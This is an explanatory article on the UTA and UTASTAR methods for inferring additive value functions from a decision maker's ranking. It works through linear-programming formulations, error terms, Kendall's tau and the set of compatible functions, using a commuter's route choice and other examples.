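# The UTA method: inferring additive value functions from ranked examples, and choosing among the many that fit

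## Additive value functions and learning them from examples

UTA is a method for inferring how a person trades off several considerations, such as price against time, from that person's ranking of a few familiar options. The name abbreviates the French *utilités additives* ("additive utilities"). Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos introduced the method in Paris in 1978. It belongs to multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices in which the options differ in several respects. A computation finds a scoring rule that reproduces the person's ranking, and the person can then use the rule to score other options. Many scoring rules usually fit a short ranking, and they may rank the other options differently. Much of the later research on UTA deals with this problem.

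### Alternatives, criteria and dominance

Decision analysts call the options being compared *alternatives*, and the person whose preferences they want to represent the *decision maker*. A *criterion* is a respect in which one alternative can be better than another, together with a scale and a preferred direction, such as lower for price or higher for comfort.

Siskos and Yannacopoulos illustrated a later version of UTA with a commuter who has five ways to get to work at rush hour. The RER is the express railway of the Paris region. Comfort is the chance of getting a seat, from 0 (none) to 3 (certain). The figures and the commuter's ranking appear in the R Project's *test UTA* (2025), a test script for the statistical language R.

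| Alternative | Price | Time (minutes) | Comfort | Commuter's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RER | 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| METRO1 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| METRO2 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| BUS | 6 | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| TAXI | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

Some comparisons don't depend on the commuter's tastes. An alternative *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. METRO2 dominates BUS because it is cheaper and faster, and neither offers any chance of a seat. RER is also cheaper than METRO1 (3 instead of 4) and takes half the time, but METRO1 offers a much better chance of a seat. Neither of these two dominates the other, and a commuter who badly wants to sit down could reasonably choose METRO1. Dominance settles only three of the ten pairs in the table, and BUS is the dominated alternative in all three.

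Whether one option dominates another also depends on which criteria are included. *Evaluation and Decision Models*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, describes Thierry, a Belgian engineering student who set out in 1993 to choose a used sports car from fourteen models. On his five criteria (cost, acceleration, pick-up in traffic, brakes and road-holding), a Peugeot 309 dominated a Renault 21. The Renault was bigger and classier, so it would not have been dominated if size or comfort had been a criterion. Each added criterion is another on which the weaker option might be better, so dominance tends to rule out fewer options as criteria are added.

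### Scores that add up

For the other seven pairs the commuter has to accept a loss on one criterion for a gain on another. An *additive value function* expresses such trade-offs as a single score:

U(a) = Σ uᵢ(gᵢ(a))

Here gᵢ(a) is the performance of alternative a on criterion i, for instance 10 minutes. The *marginal value function* uᵢ turns that performance into a share of the score, and the shares add up to U(a). Each uᵢ never falls as performance improves. U represents the decision maker's preferences if U(a) ≥ U(b) exactly when the decision maker finds a at least as good as b. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) still describes the additive model as the standard one for alternatives with several criteria.

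Such scores have no natural zero or unit, so analysts fix both by convention. The worst level on each criterion gets the value 0, and the values of the best levels sum to 1. For the commuter, a price of 30, a journey of 40 minutes and no chance of a seat are each worth 0. An imaginary journey that cost 2, took 10 minutes and guaranteed a seat would score 1. A criterion's *weight* is the value of its best level.

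Suppose price has a weight of 0.56, time 0.38 and comfort 0.06, and each marginal value function is a straight line. Each unit of money saved then adds 0.02 to the score, each minute saved about 0.013, and each extra level of comfort 0.02.

| Alternative | Value from price | Value from time | Value from comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RER | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| METRO1 | 0.52 | 0.253 | 0.04 | 0.813 |
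| METRO2 | 0.56 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.813 |
| BUS | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| TAXI | 0 | 0.127 | 0.06 | 0.187 |

The scores reproduce the commuter's ranking, including the tie between the two metro routes. METRO1 costs two units more than the other but is two levels more comfortable, and with these weights the two differences cancel.

Marginal value functions need not be straight lines. Thierry regarded a car as useless for racing if it took more than 29 seconds to cover a kilometre from a standing start. An improvement from 29.6 to 29 seconds was therefore worth much less to him than one from 29 to 28.3, although the second improvement is only a tenth of a second larger. A weighted average of the raw measurements would count the two improvements almost equally. An additive value function can represent his preference because its marginal value function for acceleration can be steep below 29 seconds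 and nearly flat above.

### What a weight measures

A weight is the value of a swing from the worst level to the best level on a particular range. The weight of 0.56 on price is therefore the value of a drop in price from 30 to 2. That range is so wide only because of the taxi, so the weight does not mean that price is the most important thing to this commuter.

If the taxi company closes, prices run from 2 to 6 and comfort from 0 to 2, while times still run from 10 to 40 minutes. On the old scale, the three swings are now worth 0.08 for price, 0.38 for time and 0.04 for comfort, a total of 0.5. Doubling them so that they sum to 1 gives weights of 0.16, 0.76 and 0.08. The commuter's tastes have not changed, since one unit of money still offsets one level of comfort, but the weight of price has dropped from 0.56 to 0.16.

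For this reason, asking which criterion matters more in the abstract yields no usable answer. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives matters more. The question becomes meaningful only with amounts attached, such as how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), written for British civil servants, also warns that people asked to weight criteria by name may give safety a very high weight even when the options hardly differ in safety, which exaggerates the effect of that small difference on the result.

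*Swing weighting* solves this by having the person compare the swings themselves. Morton tells a house buyer to imagine owning a house with the worst level on every criterion, and a fairy godmother who offers to raise one criterion to its best level. The buyer ranks the possible improvements, then says how much each is worth as a fraction of the first. The commuter in the illustration would first cut the price from 30 to 2, and would judge the cut in time from 40 to 10 minutes about two-thirds as valuable.

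### When preferences allow a sum

Some preferences do not fit any additive value function. The function gives every alternative a number, so the decision maker must be able to compare any two alternatives, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to chocolate and chocolate to tea has preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

Adding the scores also requires *preferential independence*. If two alternatives have the same levels on some criteria, changing those levels identically for both must not change the decision maker's preference between them. Wine is the usual counterexample. Many people prefer red to white with meat but white to red with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the dish the two meals share.

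The commuter's preferences could also violate the condition. METRO1 and METRO2 both take 20 minutes, and the commuter is indifferent between them. In an additive function, the value of the shared 20 minutes cancels out, so the commuter would also have to be indifferent if both rides took 40 minutes. But someone who would pay two units of money for a seat on a short ride may well pay more for one on a long ride. An additive function of price, time and comfort as they stand cannot represent that person's preferences.

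Criteria may be statistically correlated without violating the independence condition. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that cars that accelerate well also tend to respond well in traffic, but Thierry could still count both criteria because independence concerns his preferences, not the data. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical warning sign in an interview is a decision maker who declines to compare two levels because "it depends" on another criterion. Redefining the criteria often removes the problem. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but has little use for both, and who can replace the two criteria with one, facilities for exercise.

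When there are only two criteria, independence is not enough to guarantee an additive value function. The decision maker's indifferences must also satisfy the Reidemeister condition, which requires certain sets of three indifferences to imply a fourth. Morton explains this condition in detail.

### Asking for trade-offs or for a ranking

Even when a decision maker's preferences have an additive form, someone still has to find the marginal value functions. The older approach is *direct elicitation*, in which an analyst builds them one by one from questions about trade-offs. Bouyssou and colleagues simulate such an interview for Thierry's choice of car. The analyst describes a car that costs 16,500 euros and takes 29.5 seconds to cover a kilometre, then asks how fast a car costing 17,500 euros would have to be for Thierry to like it equally. He answers 29.2 seconds. The analyst repeats the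 question with each answer as the new time for the cheaper car, and Thierry gives 28.9, 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1. Every step offsets the same 1,000 euros, so every step has the same value. The first two steps are 0.3 seconds each and the later ones 0.2, so a tenth of a second is worth more to him at the fast end of the scale.

Those six questions cover half the range of one criterion, and the analyst must still cover the other half and then the other criteria. The questions are hard because few people have practice naming the exact point at which they are indifferent between two imaginary cars. Bouyssou and colleagues also note that a different starting point may produce different answers. The technique also needs a finely graded scale, so it could not adjust the commuter's comfort, which has only four levels.

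UTA starts with the decision maker comparing a few alternatives as wholes. The analyst then looks for marginal value functions that account for the result. Decision analysts call this *preference disaggregation*, because it breaks an overall judgment down into contributions from the separate criteria. The alternatives being judged, called *reference alternatives*, may be options from past decisions, a few of the options now under consideration, or invented ones that are easy to compare. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) recommends, for practical reasons, keeping them far fewer than the alternatives the model must eventually rank. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski use separate comparisons between pairs of reference alternatives instead of requiring a complete ranking. Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis (2016) explain in *UTA Methods* that UTA assumes the axioms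 of multi-attribute theory and changes only how the analyst arrives at the functions.

Ranking examples requires less of the decision maker than direct elicitation. A commuter who has tried all five routes can rank them from experience without knowing what a marginal value function is or stating how much better one route is than another. Not having to state strength of preference matters because, according to the Government Analysis Function, people give much the same order of preference when asked again, but their direct ratings of how strongly they prefer something are less repeatable. Ranking whole alternatives does, however, require weighing all the criteria together, a task that direct elicitation splits into smaller pieces. That is a good reason to keep the reference alternatives few and familiar. A ranking also carries less information than exact trade-offs.

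Thierry also tried the indirect approach, some time after he had chosen his car. He ranked five of the fourteen cars, and Prefcalc, a program based on UTA, computed an additive value function that reproduced his order. It gave cost a weight of 0.43 and acceleration 0.23, and he recognised his own priorities in both. He objected that braking had a weight of only 0.01 against 0.2 for road-holding, since he cared about them equally, and he set both to 0.1 by hand. Under the adjusted function, the Peugeot he had chosen came first. This is weak evidence for the method, because the Peugeot was already at the top of the ranking he had entered. His objection to the braking weight is more informative, because it shows that he could spot a wrong weight when he saw it, although he had never had to supply one.

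### Origins of the method

The idea of recovering a formula from overall judgments is older than UTA. In 1955 Abraham Charnes and colleagues used linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to work out a formula for executive pay that agreed as closely as possible with known salaries and with comparisons between positions. Their approach grew into *goal programming*, which minimises the total deviation from targets that cannot all be met exactly. Later in the decade other researchers applied the same principle to fitting lines through data.

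In 1973, V. Srinivasan and Allan Shocker applied it to preferences, inferring the weights of a linear value function from a person's choices between pairs of alternatives. Their functions were straight lines, so they had the limitation that Thierry's view of acceleration illustrates. Forrest Young and colleagues soon used a form of least squares to fit more flexible additive functions to rankings, but their procedure was not guaranteed to find the closest possible fit.

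Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos obtained both the flexibility and the guarantee by building each marginal value function from several straight pieces, so that linear programming could still solve the problem. They first described the method in a 1978 report from LAMSADE, a research laboratory at the Université Paris-Dauphine. LAMSADE's *Publications of E. Jacquet-Lagrèze* lists the report under a French title that means "a method for constructing additive utility functions that explain an overall preference". Analysts today more often say "value" here and use "utility" for choices that involve risk. Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982) then published the method in a journal article, *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*. The title refers to a set of functions because usually more than one function fits a ranking.

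## How UTA fits a value function to a ranking

Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos call UTA an *ordinal regression*. Ordinary regression fits a formula to measured numbers, but a ranking contains only an order, so UTA looks for a formula whose scores fall in that order.

Linear programming can find such a formula only if there are a finite number of unknowns and every condition on them is linear, meaning that it adds up fixed multiples of the unknowns. A freely drawn curve has infinitely many values, so the first step is to describe each marginal value function by its values at a few points.

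### Breakpoints and interpolation

The analyst cuts the scale of each criterion into equal intervals, and the ends of the intervals are the breakpoints. If criterion i has αᵢ breakpoints, numbered from the worst level to the best, breakpoint j lies at

gᵢʲ = worst level + (j − 1)/(αᵢ − 1) × (best level − worst level)

For the commuter's five routes, Siskos's lecture slides *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* (2018) use three breakpoints for price (30, 16 and 2) and four for time (40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes). Comfort has only four levels, so each level is a breakpoint. *Improving preference disaggregation in multicriteria decision making* (Campello, BenAmor and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that only a continuous or very finely graded scale needs to be divided into intervals, while a scale with few grades uses every grade as a breakpoint.

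The unknowns are the marginal values at the breakpoints. With the worst levels fixed at 0, the commuter has eight unknowns: two for price, three for time and three for comfort. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the function is a straight line, so a performance x in that interval has the value

uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(gᵢʲ) + (x − gᵢʲ)/(gᵢʲ⁺¹ − gᵢʲ) × [uᵢ(gᵢʲ⁺¹) − uᵢ(gᵢʲ)]

This is linear interpolation. RER costs 3, which is 13/14 of the way from 16 to 2. Its value for price is therefore 1/14 of u₁(16) plus 13/14 of u₁(2), or about 0.07u₁(16) + 0.93u₁(2). The fractions depend only on the data, so the unknowns never multiply one another and the expression stays linear. The times and comfort levels all fall exactly on breakpoints, and the five scores become

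- U(RER) = 0.07u₁(16) + 0.93u₁(2) + u₂(10) + u₃(1)
- U(METRO1) = 0.14u₁(16) + 0.86u₁(2) + u₂(20) + u₃(2)
- U(METRO2) = u₁(2) + u₂(20)
- U(BUS) = 0.29u₁(16) + 0.71u₁(2)
- U(TAXI) = u₂(30) + u₃(3)

### Turning the ranking into constraints

The analyst lists the reference alternatives from best to worst and writes one constraint for each pair of neighbours. The constraint is U(a) − U(b) ≥ δ if the decision maker prefers a to b, and U(a) − U(b) = 0 if the decision maker is indifferent between them.

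UTA needs the discrimination threshold δ because a linear program cannot work with the condition "greater than 0". There is no smallest positive number, so the program needs a definite minimum gap. Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, point out that the choice of δ can influence the result and advise starting with a small value. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so a ranking with many positions leaves little room for each gap. Despotis and Yannacopoulos (1990), in *Méthode d'estimation d'utilités additives concaves en programmation linéaire multiobjectifs*, therefore suggest keeping δ below 1/Q, where Q is the number of distinct positions. For the commuter's ranking, which has four positions, the limit is 0.25, and Siskos uses 0.05.

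Five alternatives form ten pairs, but UTA needs constraints only for the four pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because the other gaps follow by addition. If RER scores at least δ more than METRO1, METRO1 scores the same as METRO2, and METRO2 scores at least δ more than BUS, then RER must score at least 2δ more than BUS. A decision maker who has compared only some of the pairs can still use the method by adding one constraint for each comparison. The R package that Meyer, Bigaret and colleagues document in *Support for the Multicriteria Decision Aiding Process* accepts either a ranking or separate preference statements.

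Two more groups of constraints hold whatever the ranking. *Monotonicity* means that a better level is never worth less than a worse one:

uᵢ(gᵢʲ⁺¹) − uᵢ(gᵢʲ) ≥ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is usually 0, though Beuthe and Scannella prefer a small positive number so that every improvement adds value. *Normalisation* means, as in the previous section, that the worst levels are worth 0 and the weights sum to 1.

### Allowing for error

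Sometimes no function satisfies all these constraints at once. A linear program with contradictory constraints has no solution, and the analyst would learn nothing about how near a function could come. Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos therefore gave each reference alternative an error σ(a), a non-negative amount added to its score. The ranking constraints apply to the corrected scores, and the program keeps the corrections as small as possible:

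- minimise F = Σ σ(a)
- subject to U(a) + σ(a) − U(b) − σ(b) ≥ δ for neighbours with a preferred to b
- U(a) + σ(a) − U(b) − σ(b) = 0 for neighbours that are tied
- monotonicity, normalisation and σ(a) ≥ 0 for every reference alternative

With large enough corrections the scores can follow any ranking, so this program always has a solution. The useful result is F*, the smallest total correction. If F* is 0, no scores need correcting and the value function is compatible with the ranking. Beuthe and Scannella note that there are then usually infinitely many compatible functions and that they can differ greatly. If F* is positive, no function with the chosen breakpoints reproduces the ranking with gaps of δ.

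UTA uses the error terms only to fit the function. When the decision maker later scores a new alternative, the score has no correction. A function with a positive F* should therefore be judged by the order of its uncorrected scores.

### Two changes in UTASTAR

Siskos and Yannacopoulos published an improved version, UTASTAR, in 1985. Their first change concerned the errors. In the original program an error can only raise a score, so when one alternative's score is too high, the others have to be raised instead. Suppose a decision maker ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D from best to worst, but a value function gives D the highest score. With δ = 0.05, the smallest corrections are as follows.

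| Alternative | Score | Corrected in UTA | Corrected in UTASTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Total error | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only D is out of place, but UTA has to raise the other three above it, so it counts the same mistake three times. If A had been the misplaced one, with a score of 0.35 and the others in order, raising A alone by 0.25 would have been enough. The original program therefore penalises overestimating a low-ranked alternative more than underestimating a high-ranked one by the same amount, although nothing in the decision maker's ranking justifies the difference.

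UTASTAR gives each alternative two non-negative errors. The overestimation error σ⁺(a) is subtracted from the score, and the underestimation error σ⁻(a) is added to it. The program minimises the sum of these errors over all alternatives.

The second change replaced the marginal values as unknowns with the steps between them:

wᵢⱼ = uᵢ(gᵢʲ⁺¹) − uᵢ(gᵢʲ)

For the commuter, w₁₁ is the value of a price cut from 30 to 16 and w₁₂ the value of a further cut from 16 to 2. The value of any breakpoint is the sum of the steps below it. A function built from non-negative steps can never fall, so monotonicity no longer needs constraints of its own: it is enough that every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0, a restriction that the standard algorithm for linear programs, the simplex method, handles automatically. The complete program is

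- minimise z = Σ [σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a)]
- subject to [U(a) − σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a)] − [U(b) − σ⁺(b) + σ⁻(b)] ≥ δ for neighbours with a preferred to b
- the same difference = 0 for neighbours that are tied
- Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1
- every wᵢⱼ, σ⁺(a) and σ⁻(a) ≥ 0

The commuter's program has eight steps and ten errors as unknowns, but only five constraints: four for the ranking and one for normalisation.

Siskos and Yannacopoulos compared the two versions on a range of experimental data. According to Siskos, UTASTAR needed fewer simplex iterations, reproduced the stated rankings more closely and left a smaller total error. The smaller error is weak evidence that UTASTAR is better, because any solution of the original program is also available to UTASTAR with all the overestimation errors set to 0, so its total error can never be larger. The design did not guarantee closer rankings, so they are better evidence.

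### The commuter's first solution

Written in steps, the commuter's scores are

- U(RER) = w₁₁ + 0.93w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ + w₂₃ + w₃₁
- U(METRO1) = w₁₁ + 0.86w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ + w₃₁ + w₃₂
- U(METRO2) = w₁₁ + w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂
- U(BUS) = w₁₁ + 0.71w₁₂
- U(TAXI) = w₂₁ + w₃₁ + w₃₂ + w₃₃

Subtracting each score from the one above it gives the left-hand sides of the constraints. With δ = 0.05, Siskos reports a solution with no error at all: w₁₁ = 0.5, w₂₁ = 0.05, w₂₃ = 0.05 and w₃₃ = 0.4, with every other step equal to 0. It passes each test:

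| Condition | Left-hand side | Result | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| RER above METRO1 | 0.07w₁₂ + w₂₃ − w₃₂ | 0 + 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 | at least 0.05 |
| METRO1 tied with METRO2 | −0.14w₁₂ + w₃₁ + w₃₂ | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| METRO2 above BUS | 0.29w₁₂ + w₂₁ + w₂₂ | 0 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | at least 0.05 |
| BUS above TAXI | w₁₁ + 0.71w₁₂ − w₂₁ − w₃₁ − w₃₂ − w₃₃ | 0.5 + 0 − 0.05 − 0 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.05 | at least 0.05 |
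| Normalisation | sum of all steps | 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 1 | 1 |

Adding up the steps gives the marginal values and the scores:

| Alternative | Value from price | Value from time | Value from comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RER | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| METRO1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| METRO2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| BUS | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TAXI | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

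The slides' calculation has a small inconsistency. The data table lists the taxi's comfort as a great chance of a seat (level 2), but the equations use a certain seat (level 3). The R Project script also uses level 3, with the same threshold and numbers of breakpoints as the slides.

The scores are in the right order, but the function is an odd description of a person's preferences. It makes a fare of 16 as good as a fare of 2. A great chance of a seat is worth no more than no chance, while a certain seat is worth 0.4. Cutting the journey from 40 to 30 minutes or from 20 to 10 has some value, but cutting it from 30 to 20 has none.

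These oddities arise because the simplex method stops at a corner of the many-sided solid formed by the linear program's solutions. At a corner, the number of nonzero unknowns cannot exceed the number of constraints, so with five constraints at least thirteen of the eighteen unknowns must be 0. All three strict preferences also hold by exactly the required 0.05. The straight-line function in the previous section, with weights of 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06, satisfies every constraint too, and it describes a much more believable commuter. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer either function, so UTASTAR ends by looking for other solutions and averaging several of them.

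A positive minimum step would rule out some of the oddities, but even a minimum that looks negligible on each step can shift a large part of the total weight. Suppose every step had to be worth at least 0.01. The tie between the two metro routes requires the two comfort steps, w₃₁ and w₃₂, to add up to one-seventh of w₁₂, the value of cutting the price from 16 to 2. The comfort steps would total at least 0.02, so the price cut would have to be worth at least 0.14 instead of nothing.

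### Rankings that no additive function fits

Consider a second commuter whose preferences violate preferential independence: a likely seat is not worth two units of money on a 20-minute ride, but it is on a 40-minute one. Let x stand for a fare of 2 with no chance of a seat, y for a fare of 4 with a great chance of one, p for 20 minutes and q for 40 minutes. The commuter prefers (x, p) to (y, p), and (y, q) to (x, q). An additive value function would have to satisfy

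u(x) + u(p) > u(y) + u(p)

u(y) + u(q) > u(x) + u(q)

where u(x) and u(y) each combine the values of a fare and a comfort level. The two left-hand sides have the same total as the two right-hand sides, so adding the inequalities gives 0 > 0. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the marginal value functions.

Adding the two inequalities also gives the smallest possible total error. With the threshold in place, each left-hand side must exceed its right-hand side by at least δ, so the sum of the left-hand sides must exceed the sum of the right-hand sides by at least 2δ. The scores cancel when the inequalities are added, so the errors must make up the whole difference. Each error contributes at most its own size, so the total error is at least 2δ. A function with u(x) = u(y) reaches this minimum if the program raises the scores of (x, p) and (y, q) by δ each. With δ = 0.05, the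 minimum total is 0.1 in both UTA and UTASTAR.

Other functions reach the same minimum. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by δ, the first statement needs no correction and the second needs 2δ. If u(y) exceeds u(x) by δ, the corrections are reversed. Any difference between these two extremes also requires a total correction of 2δ, so minimising the error does not show which statement to question. Despotis and Yannacopoulos note that an error does not always mean a wrong order. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by only half of δ, the first statement needs a correction even though the uncorrected scores already put x and y in the right order.

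A careless entry in the ranking produces a different pattern, in which the marginal value functions can become flat over a wide range. METRO2 dominates BUS, so a decision maker who puts BUS above METRO2 contradicts monotonicity with that one statement. The least error is then δ, and the program reaches it only by giving no value to METRO2's advantages. Any value for a fare of 2 over a fare of 6, or for a journey of 20 minutes over one of 40, would increase the error. If other statements in the ranking show that money and time matter, they will limit the flattening, but the total error will be larger.

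### Kendall's τ

The total error is a poor measure of fit on its own. The second commuter's total would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 if the analyst set δ to 0.01 instead of 0.05, even though the two statements would contradict each other just as much. Despotis and Yannacopoulos found by experiment that the minimum total error is a linear function of δ. This minimum also tends to grow with the number of reference alternatives.

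Analysts therefore also compare the stated ranking with the ranking by uncorrected scores, using *Kendall's τ*. For m alternatives without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (m(m − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. When a pair is tied in only one ranking, a common convention counts it as half an agreement and half a disagreement. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. If two rankings of five alternatives differ only in the order of the last two, nine of the ten pairs agree, so τ is 0.8 and the share is 90%. An unrelated ranking would get about half the pairs right, so the share has to be well above 50% to show that two rankings are similar.

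Siskos (1983), in *Application de la méthode UTA I à un problème de sélection*, reports a real case with a poor fit. A French furniture maker sold its products through 666 shops and wanted to choose 150 of them to carry a new line and share the advertising costs. Seven sales representatives rated the shops on twelve criteria. The managing director ranked 50 shops by picking the best of those he knew well, then the best of the remainder, and so on. The least total error was 1.872, an average of 0.037 per shop, more than seven times the threshold of 0.005. Siskos had chosen that threshold because it gave the highest τ, but τ was still only 0.36, with 68% of the pairs in the director's order.

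Siskos was not surprised, because the ranking reflected one person's view of the shops and the ratings those of seven others. There was no reason to expect a single additive function to connect them exactly.

Minimising the total error does not necessarily maximise τ. Despotis and Yannacopoulos tested this indirectly when they added a constraint to UTASTAR that no step on a criterion may be worth more than the step before it. They ran both versions on ten problems with three to five criteria and eight to ten alternatives, using ten rankings for each problem. Adding a constraint can't reduce the minimum error, yet τ rose in 18% of the cases, while it fell in 62% and stayed the same in 20%. One large error may put fewer pairs in the wrong order than several small errors on alternatives with close scores. Beuthe and Scannella also warn that a function with more than the minimum error may give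 the best ranking.

### Remedies for a poor fit

Greco and colleagues list three options for when the minimum error is positive: use more linear pieces, revise the ranking, or accept some error and look for a function that comes close enough.

More pieces help when the value functions are too rigid to fit the preferences. Suppose a commuter would not pay four extra units to shorten a journey from 40 to 30 minutes, but would pay them to shorten one from 20 to 10. If the value function for time is a single straight line, ten minutes are worth the same at any journey length, so the two statements contradict each other and the least error is 2δ. One breakpoint at 25 minutes removes the contradiction, because the function can then be flat for long journeys and steep for short ones. The second commuter's statements about seats had the same least error, but no number of breakpoints would have helped.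 You therefore cannot tell from the size of the error whether more pieces will work, but you can find out by adding some and running the program again. Once every performance of a reference alternative has its own breakpoint, further breakpoints cannot make a new ranking possible. Extra pieces also make the model less constrained, and how much of a drawback this is depends on which shapes are plausible.

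Revising the ranking makes sense if the decision maker was mistaken or has changed their mind. Greco and colleagues mention a preference for a dominated alternative, unstable preferences, and criteria that influenced the judgment but are missing from the table. If criteria are missing, the table needs to change more than the ranking does. In the furniture study, Siskos first fitted a ranking by the sales director. The results led the managing director to drop ease of access, which explained nothing, and split the shopkeeper's dynamism into two criteria before providing the ranking of 50 shops. The second commuter could similarly replace the chance of a seat with the expected minutes of standing. A seat saves more standing on a long ride than on a short one, so an additive function of price, time and standing could fit both statements.

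A decision maker who keeps revising the ranking until the error disappears may end up with a ranking that fits the additive model instead of one they believe. The second commuter, for instance, could reach zero error by ranking the options as if a seat mattered no more on a long ride than on a short one, even though it does matter more to them.

If the decision maker stands by the ranking, the analyst can tolerate some error. The program then keeps the total error below a limit slightly above the minimum, and the analyst considers the functions that meet this limit. Greco and colleagues stress that the decision maker must then accept that no function will reproduce all the statements. Even a small allowance can change the weights. In the furniture study, Siskos raised the limit from 1.872 to 2.2 and looked for the function that gave the most weight to criteria concerning the shopkeeper. The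 weight of the first dynamism criterion rose from 41% to 52% and that of turnover fell from 44% to 34%, while the share of pairs in the right order fell only from 68% to 67%. Siskos judged the original function stable enough and used it to rank all 666 shops. The company then adjusted the order slightly for local competition and the risk of offending good customers.

The errors can have different weights. One variant in Siskos's lecture slides attaches an error to each comparison instead of each alternative, and weights it according to the decision maker's confidence in that comparison. Minimising the weighted total then tends to put the errors on the comparisons the decision maker is least sure of.

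A different approach is to drop statements altogether, and as few of them as possible. Greco and colleagues do this with a *0–1 program*, a linear program in which some unknowns may only be 0 or 1. Each comparison of a with b has such a switch, v(a,b), and the program is

- minimise Σ v(a,b)
- subject to U(a) − U(b) + M·v(a,b) ≥ δ for each pair with a preferred to b
- U(a) − U(b) + M·v(a,b) ≥ 0 and U(b) − U(a) + M·v(a,b) ≥ 0 for each tied pair
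- monotonicity and normalisation, without error terms

M is a constant large enough to cancel a constraint, and 2 is sufficient. Two scores never differ by more than 1, so setting a switch to 1 makes its constraint true for any value function, which in effect deletes the statement. The minimum is therefore the smallest number of statements that must be removed for some value function to fit the rest. The program has to include every pair in a ranking, because if it included only neighbouring pairs, removing one would also remove the other comparisons that depend on it.

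Several sets of statements may tie for smallest. To find the others, the analyst adds a constraint that forbids the set already found and solves the program again. For the second commuter, the first run might delete the statement about the short ride. The next run would then delete the statement about the long ride, and no other single deletion works. The commuter can then decide which statement, if either, to give up. A statement that places BUS above METRO2 contradicts monotonicity by itself, so it belongs to every set, and the first run finds this kind of mistake.

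The total error can be small even when a function gets many close pairs slightly wrong. Counting deleted statements avoids this weakness, but it treats a near miss the same as a complete reversal. When the program covers all pairs of a ranking without ties, the number of deleted statements is the number of pairs that the function fails to put in order by at least δ. Minimising this number therefore maximises τ directly, except that the count also includes pairs whose order is right but whose gap is smaller than δ. The computation is harder, because 50 shops give 1,225 pairs, each with its own switch, and a solver may have to try many combinations of switches. The ordinary linear program for the furniture maker took about a minute on an IBM mainframe of the time.

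## Why many value functions fit the same ranking

Infinitely many value functions fit the commuter's ranking, and they can differ widely. Among them, the straight-line function gives comfort a weight of 0.06 and UTASTAR's first solution gives it 0.40. Some differences are only in the units of the score and do not affect any ranking. The rest concern the commuter's tastes and can change the order of options the commuter has not yet ranked.

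### The compatible set

The *compatible set* contains all the compatible value functions of the chosen form, meaning those that reproduce every stated comparison. With the breakpoints of the previous section, eight steps describe the commuter's function completely, so each function is a point with eight coordinates. The point belongs to the compatible set if no step is negative, the steps sum to 1, and the steps satisfy the four conditions from the ranking. With exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and with C for the weight of comfort, these are

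- RER above METRO1: w₁₂/14 + w₂₃ − w₃₂ ≥ 0.05
- METRO1 tied with METRO2: w₃₁ + w₃₂ = w₁₂/7
- METRO2 above BUS: 2w₁₂/7 + w₂₁ + w₂₂ ≥ 0.05
- BUS above TAXI: w₁₁ + 5w₁₂/7 − w₂₁ − C ≥ 0.05

The points that satisfy an inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary, and those that satisfy an equation lie in a flat slice of the space. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a *polytope*, a bounded shape with flat faces, like a polygon or a cut gemstone, in any number of dimensions. The commuter's polytope has six dimensions because the tie and the normalisation each remove one of the original eight.

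The polytope is convex because all the conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two compatible functions is also compatible. For example, averaging the straight-line function and UTASTAR's first solution gives a compatible function with weights of 0.53 for price, 0.24 for time and 0.23 for comfort. If there are two different compatible functions, there are therefore infinitely many, and the possible weights of each criterion form an interval.

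### Differences that normalisation removes

Suppose an analyst replaces every marginal value function uᵢ with

vᵢ = k·uᵢ + hᵢ, where k > 0

The factor k is the same for all criteria, but each criterion may have its own constant hᵢ. The score of every alternative changes from U(a) to k·U(a) + Σhᵢ. Every difference between two scores is multiplied by k, so the ranking stays the same, just as the order of temperatures does when they are converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. With k = 100 and a constant of 10 on price alone, the straight-line scores of RER and METRO1 go from 0.94 and 0.813 to 104 and 91.3.

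Normalisation removes this freedom. Setting the value of each criterion's worst level to 0 forces every hᵢ to be 0, and setting the sum of the best levels' values to 1 then forces k to be 1.

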